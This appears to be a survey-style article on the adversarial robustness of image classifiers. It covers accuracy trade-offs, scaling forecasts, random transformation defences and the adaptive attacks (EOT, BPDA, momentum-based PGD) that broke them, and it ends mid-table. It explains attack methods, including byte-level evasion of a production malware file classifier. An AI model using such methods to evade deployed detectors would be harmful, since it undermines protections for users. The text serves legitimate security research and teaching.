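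The other gaps are also approximate, because the ordinary accuracies come from papers that used different training recipes. Bunzel gives an accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench measured 94.78% for its own copy.

The averages also mix old models with new ones. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, so someone choosing a model today can expect to lose less clean accuracy than the average loss. But some loss remains, and on the harder datasets even the best robust models still misclassify a large share of attacked images.

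### Would more computing power close the gap?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. The best robust accuracy rose steadily but slowly with computing power, and by less than accuracy does in ordinary training. The best predictors of a model's robustness were whether it was trained on synthetic images, its loss and its number of parameters (adjustable weights). With synthetic images, the choice between PGD training and TRADES mattered less, and size mattered more.

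Bartoldson and colleagues turned this into a forecast. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they agree. Then they fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

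L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their training runs. B and E increase when the synthetic images are worse.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record model was too large for its data. When Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% record. A model trained only on synthetic images, without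 real photographs, still reached 71.7%.

The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record model took more than 10²¹ operations.

To find out why the curve should stop at 90%, three of the researchers tried to label the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the attack had either left no recognisable object or produced a different one, such as a convincing deer in place of a horse. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy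 rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude and the other depends on three people. Those people also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The invalid images are more convincing, because anyone can look at them. For 39% of them, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied robust ImageNet classifiers and concluded that robustness does not guarantee that a network categorises images as people do, so this agreement does not show that robust networks generally see as people do.

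This 2024 forecast assumed the networks and training methods of that time. Nobody has beaten the record since, which fits the prediction that further gains would be slow and expensive. It could also mean that few groups have tried, given what an attempt costs. Bartoldson and colleagues expected progress to come from better algorithms and architectures, which their formula doesn't cover.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

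*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy must conflict. It uses an artificial classification problem with one reliable feature and many weakly informative ones.

Suppose each input is a cat (y = +1) or a dog (y = −1) with equal probability. The strong feature x₁ equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts y barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that predicts y from the sign of this average is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

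An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. Robustness here lowers accuracy without an attack by almost five points because it requires giving up informative features.

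No cleverer classifier escapes. After the attack, a cat's weak features have exactly the same distribution as those of an unaltered dog. To get most attacked cats right, a classifier has to answer "cat" whenever x₁ points to a cat and the weak features point to a dog. That describes 95% of attacked cats, but also 5% of ordinary dogs. Each point of error on ordinary dogs can therefore gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy on cats, and the same holds with the animals exchanged. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, then

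robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. This bound applies to every classifier, so more data or better training wouldn't raise it. How much real photographs resemble this problem remains an open question.

One reply is that much of the conflict in practice comes from a shortage of data. In the WideResNet-70-16 table, clean accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy by more than thirteen between the first row and the last. Additional images could not have raised both so far if the two conflicted as they do in the artificial problem. Wang and colleagues also gave this reply some theoretical support by analysing a simple case in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. In that case, the disadvantage of robust learning grows with the number of input values d, but on the order of √d unlabelled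 examples are enough to remove it.

Wang and colleagues put more of the blame on the training method. Their method weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under plain PGD training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. But a network of the same type without adversarial training reaches 93.02% clean accuracy according to Bunzel, so the method recovered less than one of the about ten percentage points lost. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, it had slightly lower clean accuracy than PGD training. Other recent methods also give up some clean accuracy, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* calls this a common trade-off.

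Combining an accurate ordinary network with a robust one has done more to preserve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS (2024), which does this, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, while the best single robust network has 75.22% and 42.66%. MixedNUTS therefore gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The user has to run two large networks, but the result shows that much of the usual loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is avoidable.

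A third reply is that the definition of robustness is at fault. The usual definition requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer has changed. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, and propose a training objective that lets the model's probabilities vary as the true ones do. In practice, their objective changed little. Their WideResNet-70-16, trained with 1 million synthetic images, has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, close to the 88.54% and 64.20% of the 2021 entry with the same design and number of images. The best support for this reply comes from the invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues, because the benchmark can count "deer" as an error even when the altered image convincingly shows a deer.

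These replies are compatible with the theorem, which proves only that some problems force a trade-off. For photographs at the usual budgets, the evidence suggests that lack of data and imperfect methods account for a large part of the loss, though nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

Outside photography, the loss of accuracy can be close to zero. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, worked on a network used at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. The crystals work only at a precise angle. As a crystal rotates, two sensors record particle losses, and the network classifies segments of the two signals to help operators find that angle. The researchers fine-tuned the trained network on PGD examples whose disturbances resemble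 sensor noise, partly shared between the sensors and partly separate.

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2% at the largest disturbance the researchers judged plausible, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice that size. Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 94.3%, but that is only one more correct answer among 296 test cases, so adversarial training appears to have left clean accuracy unchanged. The researchers suggest that the adversarial examples served as useful additional data, since they had only 1,689 labelled cases. The robustness figures come from PGD alone, so stronger attacks might lower them.

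### Attacks the training did not prepare for

A model trained at 8/255 in L∞ has learned to resist exactly that kind of change. Training for a larger budget is possible, but the price climbs quickly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained one-step models for CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested each with AutoAttack:

| Budget (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
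|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% |

Networks trained with ten-step PGD also lose accuracy as the perturbations grow. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

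Robustness also transfers poorly from one norm to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and found that the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 points. This gap is unsurprising because the standard L2 budget allows a far larger change to a single colour value than any common L∞ budget does. Other attacks change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) developed such an attack and tested it on nine RobustBench models trained for L∞ or L2, changing at most 20 of 1,024 pixels.

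An adversarial patch, which replaces a small region of the image, also lies outside the usual norm budgets, as does a slight rotation. PGD training at 8/255 includes no examples of either, and a high RobustBench score is not evidence of resistance to them. Adversarial training can improve robustness to changes it did not include, but unevenly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on changes an attacker could make without gradient access, including geometric masks and style shifts. Adversarial fine-tuning made a standard ImageNet network more robust to structural changes but not to colour changes.

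### A file classifier at Gmail

The limits of a fixed budget matter more when attackers aren't restricted to small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, a network that helps Gmail identify file types. Magika uses 1,536 bytes of an attachment to select which specialised scanner should examine the file, so a mistake can send a malicious document to a scanner that can't interpret it. In the study, changing 13 bytes was enough to cause such a mistake for 90% of files without breaking them.

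They tried adversarial training. Since Magika was public, they assumed that Google would keep a second, private version and that attackers would prepare their files against the public one. They changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of each training file to fool the public model, and trained the private model to label both the original and the altered file correctly.

The private models resisted changes up to the size they had trained on. Beyond that size, attacks soon succeeded almost every time. Clean accuracy fell from 99% without adversarial training to 97% with training on 10-byte changes and below 90% with 15-byte changes. The researchers considered even a small drop serious for a service that handles attachments for millions of people, and did not pursue the method further. Google instead adopted a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network.

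This was a milder form of adversarial training than the one Mądry and colleagues proposed, because the attack always targeted the fixed public model instead of the model being trained. The full version might have held up better, but it would still have needed a budget limiting how much the attack could change each file, and there is no good way to choose one for malware. For photographs, such a limit at least roughly keeps the picture looking the same. A malicious file only has to keep working, and its author can often alter a thousand bytes as easily as ten.

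### Language models

Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't change by a small amount such as 8/255. However, a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. One form of adversarial training therefore runs PGD on the embeddings and trains the model to give the right output anyway. This avoids a slow search through possible replacement words, but the shifted embeddings usually correspond to no real text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the slower alternative, which trains on altered text, with classifiers built on the Pythia family of language models. In a spam-filtering task, a model ten times as large needed only about 38% as many training examples to push a strong attack's success rate below 10%, but each round of training took more compute. When training used a weaker attack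 that tried random tokens, no model of any size reached that goal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested small vision-language models, recommends adversarial training mainly for security applications because it can make a model worse at everything else.

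## How do random transformation defences work, and did they survive adaptive attacks?

Unlike adversarial training, which changes a network's weights, a random transformation defence randomly changes the input image. This takes little computation, and some versions need no retraining. Between 2017 and 2019, papers on three such defences reported much better results on ImageNet, under most attacks, than the adversarially trained models used for comparison. Other researchers then built attacks that took the randomness into account. Under these attacks, two of the defences lost all their robustness, and a re-implementation of the third kept about half the robustness measured with the original type of test.

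### Why a random shift can undo an attack

An attacker chooses each change to a colour value according to the weight that will multiply it. Take again the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, which gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.5. Moving every colour value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowered that score by 0.96. Now suppose that the signs of the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, and that the defence moves the picture one pixel to the right. Suppose also that the unaltered picture still scores 0.5 after the move. Each of the attacker's changes is now multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight, so only half of them lower the score. The score shifts by about 0.017, no more than it would under random noise.

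Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, found a similar effect in deep networks. They placed 330 by 330 pixel images in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows four positions, then prepared attacks for three positions and tested them on the fourth. Under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, the ImageNet network Inception-v3 had 0.9% accuracy in the three positions and 97.2% in the fourth. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also keeps its changes small, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 70.2%. But under FGSM with a budget of 10/255, it rose only from 34.5% to 38.8%.

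A random change in brightness, which moves no pixels, raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%, so changes in position can't be the whole explanation. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the image back across it. The high accuracy figures in early papers are probably due in large part to attacks designed to make the smallest possible change.

### One pass, a vote or an average

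With a random defence, the same image can get different labels on different runs. The simplest design classifies one altered copy and does nothing to reduce this variation. Others classify many copies and either take a majority vote or average the class probabilities.

The choice between voting, averaging and a single pass can change the answer. Suppose a defence makes five copies of a cat picture, and the network gives "dog" 55% on three of them and "cat" 95% on the other two. A vote returns "dog" by three to two, while the average gives "cat" 65%. A single pass returns "cat" two times in five. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared ways of combining copies and chose to average the probabilities. Voting gave poor clean accuracy, and averaging the raw scores gave poor robustness.

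Researchers also have to decide when an attack on a random defence has succeeded. If an altered image fools the model on 30% of passes, average accuracy on it is 70%, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Sitawarin and colleagues reported the average over ten runs, which makes the defence look stronger, although they thought that counting a single success might be more realistic in some settings.

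### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues defend a network by enlarging each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. An image of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 12,528 possible combinations of width and position. They tested the defence on ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. Without an attack, the randomness lowered accuracy from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network.

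They then tried three attackers. The first ignored the defence, the second prepared for one fixed pattern, and the third prepared for 21 patterns at once. Inception-v3 with the defence had these accuracies:

| Attacker prepares for | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network without the defence | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 patterns | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

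The last row shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy by 34 points when it was prepared for less than 0.2% of the patterns. This was reason to suspect that a stronger attack could do more damage, but Xie and colleagues didn't test one because they considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

They also entered the defence in Google Brain's contest for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. They placed it in front of an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 patterns. The entry scored 0.924 and came second of 107. The same network without the random layers scored 0.773 and came 56th.

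The contest was a fairer test than most because independent teams wrote the attacks, but nobody could tailor an attack to this entry. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers ran every attack on the same set of images and gave all the results to every defence, so each attack had to produce images that would work against all the defences.

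### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attack Xie and colleagues had ruled out was practical. Their tool was expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and others had introduced the year before. The attacker looks for one change δ that raises the average loss over all the transformations t that the defence might draw from its distribution T:

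max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ]

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

∇ E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) × [ ∇L(f(t₁(x + δ)), y) + … + ∇L(f(tₖ(x + δ)), y) ]

The attack is PGD, except that at each step the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient through each and follows the average. The attacker doesn't have to go through all 12,528 patterns, because a sample is enough to estimate the average gradient. According to Athalye and colleagues, the earlier 21-pattern attack failed because it used the same patterns throughout and overfitted to them.

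In the linear example, an attacker who doesn't know whether the picture will move averages the weights for the two positions. The two weights have the same sign at about half of the 3,072 values, and the attacker changes those values by the full 8/255. The weights cancel at the rest, so the attacker leaves those unchanged. This lowers the score by 0.48 whether or not the picture moves. The random shift therefore halves the effect of the strongest attack, which is still stronger than noise.

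EOT lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 defended by random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0.0%, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. It also made the network return a wrong label the researchers had picked at random, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Quilting, and steps that have no gradient

EOT needs a gradient through each transformation, and some transformations have none that an attacker can use. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, saw this as a strength. They tested five transformations on ImageNet:

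- **Cropping and rescaling** averages the predictions over 30 random crops of the image.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each colour value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail.
- **Total variance minimisation** keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits them.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which it takes from a database of a million patches from clean photographs. For each spot it finds the ten closest patches and picks one at random.

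Quilting is appealing because the finished picture contains no pixels that the attacker changed, but the attacker can still influence which patches the defence chooses.

The results depended on what the attacker knew. Guo and colleagues retrained networks on transformed images and tested them on adversarial images made for an ordinary network. Their best combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting had about 71% accuracy under attack and 75% without an attack. When the attacker had access to the retrained network, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was between 31% and 48% for the three random methods. None of these attacks took the transformation into account, and the researchers left attacks that do to future work.

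They also compared their defences with an adversarially trained network, which had only 1.84% accuracy under DeepFool. That network was trained on single-step FGSM examples, so we can't infer from this comparison how the transformations would have compared with PGD training.

Athalye and colleagues dealt with the missing gradients through backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Consider rounding to eight levels, which lie 1/7 apart. Between jumps the output is flat, so the slope is zero and the attacker has nothing to follow. However, rounding never moves a value by more than 1/14, so it almost leaves the image as it was. The attacker runs the real rounding step g when computing the network's output, but on the way back pretends that g did nothing and had a slope of 1:

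∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If a transformation alters the image too much for this shortcut to work, the attacker can train a small network to imitate the transformation and use that network's gradient on the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the real transformation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the imitation there too made the attack far weaker or useless.

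Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG compression, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting. At the smallest budget in the original paper, a change whose length is 1% of the image's own, the strongest defences had kept more than 60% accuracy. The new attacks reduced this to 0%. However, the defences' designers told Athalye and colleagues that quilting might resist attacks better if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked.

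### How common gradient masking was

Both defences had relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it by design. It can include steps with no usable gradient, make the gradient random, or chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

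Some symptoms of masking are easy to check for. Something is wrong with the test if a single-step attack does better than PGD, if an attack without gradients does better than one with them, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows and reach zero when the budget is unlimited.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A year later, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, accepted that each transformation was weak on its own and asked whether many together might be strong. Their defence, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including swirls, noise, colour shifts, blurring and JPEG compression. For each image it picks up to ten and applies them in random order with random settings. The team's own account, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage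 of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives these results for ImageNet:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The claimed 24-fold improvement is 36 divided by 1.5, so it reflects the comparison model's weakness as much as BaRT's strength. The team did take adaptive attacks seriously, though, using both EOT and BPDA with 40 random draws for each gradient estimate. The attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX machine.

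They also found that, with ten transformations, successive PGD steps were almost at right angles to each other. They concluded that no single change to the input could remain effective under so many transformations. But gradient estimates that were mostly noise or error would produce the same pattern, and later work points to that explanation.

The code for BaRT was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version with help from its designers. They tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. The BaRT team had trained small networks to imitate most of the transformations and taken the gradients from those. Yet 21 of the 26 transformations in the new version have gradients that the attacker can compute directly. Using them made a large difference:

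| Gradients the attacker uses | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| From imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| As if each transformation did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever they exist, BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitation networks did worse than no imitation. Each output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move a pixel much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. With ten transformations in a row, one bad gradient can ruin the gradient for the whole sequence.

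The fall from 52% to 25% was measured on a different dataset with a re-implementation, so it can't be subtracted from the original 36%. But it does show that the kind of attack used in the original test was much too weak.

### A stronger attack on a better defence

BaRT's designers had chosen its settings largely by eye, so a better-tuned version might have survived attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build one, starting with 33 transformations that all had usable gradients, or smooth substitutes for them, and searching automatically for the most robust settings. The final version for Imagenette applies 14 transformations from a set of 18 and averages the probabilities over 20 copies.

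The defence looked excellent at first, since standard EOT lowered its accuracy only from 89% on clean inputs to 71%. A stronger attack then lowered its accuracy to 6%.

The difference came mainly from noise in the gradient estimates. Suppose the true slope at one pixel is 1, and a single random draw gives this slope plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging ten draws reduces the noise to about 3.2, and the estimate then has the correct sign only 62% of the time. PGD follows only the sign, so almost four moves in ten go the wrong way. The attack of Sitawarin and colleagues reduces this noise in several ways:

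- Within each step it applies the transformations to every copy in the same order. This change alone took standard EOT from 71% to 51%.
- It averages the network's raw scores over the copies and then widens the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. Standard EOT computes a separate cross-entropy loss for each copy.
- It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, which varies less between draws.
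- It keeps running averages of earlier steps (momentum), so that consistent directions build up and random ones cancel.

Momentum was the most important part of the new attack. Without it, the attack lowered accuracy only to 51%, while the improved momentum without the new loss lowered it to 23%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, so a short test would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

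The researchers also tested each type of transformation separately. Accuracy under attack was 8% with noise, 4% with lossy compression, 1% with geometric changes, and 0% with blurring, colour changes, edge detection or stylisation. Randomised smoothing, which has a provable robustness guarantee, also uses noise.

### Why AutoAttack was misleading

AutoAttack left the same tuned defence with 85% accuracy, even though Sitawarin and colleagues had combined the attack with EOT. Anyone who relied on this standard tool would have thought the defence was highly robust.

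AutoAttack is designed for models that always give the same answer to the same input. To save time, its attacks usually stop working on an image once the model misclassifies it. But a random defence may misclassify an image once by chance. AutoAttack then keeps an image that the defence will probably classify correctly on the next run, instead of searching for one that the defence misclassifies on most runs.

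Early stopping explains only part of AutoAttack's weakness. When the researchers counted every image that the defence misclassified even once during the attack as an error, accuracy was still 77%, far above the 6% left by the better attack. AutoAttack's mode for random models, which uses 20 draws per gradient, did worse still and left accuracy at 88.6%, hardly below the clean figure.

### Combining random transformations with adversarial training

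The NIPS contest suggested that the two defences work well together, since adding random layers had moved an adversarially trained network from 56th place to second. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the combination against an adaptive attacker. They trained their tuned defence on adversarial examples from 50 steps of their own attack, and compared it with PGD training and TRADES:

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
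|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Both | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

The budgets were 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, adversarial training added almost nothing to the robustness of random transformations. On CIFAR-10 it added 11 points, but the combination was still less robust than PGD training or TRADES without randomness and had slightly lower clean accuracy.

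The likely reason is that randomness slows the defender's training as well as the attacker, because both need to compute strong adversarial examples. Ten PGD steps are usually enough to train an ordinary network well. Against the random model, even 50 steps produced weak examples, and a network trained on weak examples learns to resist only those. Sitawarin and colleagues thought that a thousand steps might work on Imagenette, but that took too much computation for them to try.

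An adaptive attack also weakened thermometer encoding, a defence without randomness that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% with BPDA, below the 47% they measured for PGD training alone. The designers had trained the network against a weaker attack of their own, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

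### Attackers who know less or have less time

Random transformations may still help against attackers who don't have the network's weights. Kurakin and colleagues similarly concluded that image preprocessing in general fails when the attacker knows about it but can work in the black-box case, and the contest's winning team used a preprocessing defence. However, the black-box attackers in the contest could not query the defence they were attacking.

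*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including BaRT, on two sets of small images. The attacker sends training images to the defence, records its outputs and trains a substitute network to reproduce them. The attacker then creates adversarial images that fool the substitute and uses them against the defence. For seven of the nine defences, accuracy under attack was less than 25 percentage points higher than that of an undefended network.

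Random defences may still be useful if they make attacks take more work. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three random defences, including the cropping method of Guo and colleagues. EOT and BPDA defeated all three, but when the researchers increased the randomness, the attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the input. They suggested that random defences might be safe where an attacker has to work in real time. NVIDIA's account of BaRT compares the defence to cryptography, where a code is secure if breaking it would take too many resources.

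Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning. If the same change defeats two defences, they don't consider one more robust because the change takes ten seconds to find instead of one. They seem to be right for most uses. Breaking a good cipher takes an astronomical amount of computation, while Sitawarin and colleagues broke their own tuned defence on university hardware in at most a few thousand steps. An attacker who has to alter a live video feed may not have time for that, but someone preparing a single image to upload can let the attack run overnight.

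## Does randomness itself make a model more robust?

Random image transformations failed against adaptive attacks, but other kinds of randomness might still work. An attacker who knows everything else about a defence still can't predict its next random draw. Networks trained on the same data can also have different weak points, so an attack on one may fail on another. If the attacker can only send queries, randomness also makes the outputs they rely on noisy.

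The argument about noisy answers has held up best. Randomness has mostly slowed attackers who have the weights without making the model safer against them, and it helps attackers who can submit the same image many times.

### Switching between networks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, trained several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. When they attacked the same image on each network, the adversarial examples lay in quite different directions. Their defence therefore uses a randomly chosen network for each input. They divided a network into blocks and made up to 30 versions of each block, and the defence picks one version per block at random. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks. To make every combination work, the researchers trained the versions of the first block,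 froze them, and then trained each version of the second block while the first kept switching.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy only from 79.17% to 78.69%. At a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded in 51.1% of attempts and a variant with a different loss in 54.5%. Both attacks always succeeded against the other random defences in the comparison, which added noise or switched off random units.

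However, the attacks were weak. Both were targeted, and targeted attacks succeed less easily than untargeted ones. The paper also gives a step size of 0.1, but the whole permitted range for a colour value is 16/255, or about 0.063. Each step would therefore send every value to one edge of the range and erase the progress of earlier steps.

### Attack and defence as a game

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a player's fixed choice can always beat it, but can't reliably beat a random choice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, apply this reasoning to classifiers. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to change the inputs. A pure Nash equilibrium would be a fixed classifier and a fixed attack where neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. Pinot and colleagues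 proved that no such pair exists if the attacker faces any penalty for changing inputs, however small.

A small drawing illustrates the benefit of randomness. In it, eight attacks succeed against an ordinary classifier. Moving the decision boundary, as adversarial training does, prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, so seven succeed. Choosing between two classifiers by coin toss leaves two attacks that always succeed and nine that succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

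Their general theorem applies to any fixed classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁, and let λ, between 0 and 1, be the attacker's penalty for changing one input, where a successful attack is worth 1. A defender who uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise does better than one who always uses h₁, provided α is below 1 and greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

The condition on α makes 1 − α less than λ, the attacker's penalty for changing an image. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, so it isn't worth making. An attack that fools only h₁ is now worth α − λ to the attacker instead of 1 − λ, so the defender gains at most 1 − α on each image. If λ is close to zero, as is usual, the guaranteed gain is too.

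Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, allowed the attacker to randomise as well. They proved that approximate equilibria then always exist, so some mixture of classifiers comes arbitrarily close to the best possible average result.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made against the first, and used the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack followed the exact average of the two networks' gradients, which seemed to be the right adaptive attack.

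### Why averaging gradients can fail

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that following the averaged gradient is the wrong way to attack a randomised ensemble. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, both 0.9. One classifier answers "cat" if the first number is positive, and the other answers "cat" if the second is. The defence picks one of them by coin toss, and the attacker can move the image an L2 distance of at most 1. Lowering the first number by 1 fools the first classifier, so the defence is wrong half the time. But an attack along the averaged gradient lowers both numbers equally, by only 0.71 each. Both classifiers still answer "cat", so the defence looks perfectly robust.

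Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time. It adjusts the change to fool each network and keeps the adjustment only if average accuracy doesn't rise. They rebuilt the mixture of Pinot and colleagues with several network designs and tested it at the usual L∞ budgets:

| Data and network | Adversarial training alone, PGD | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
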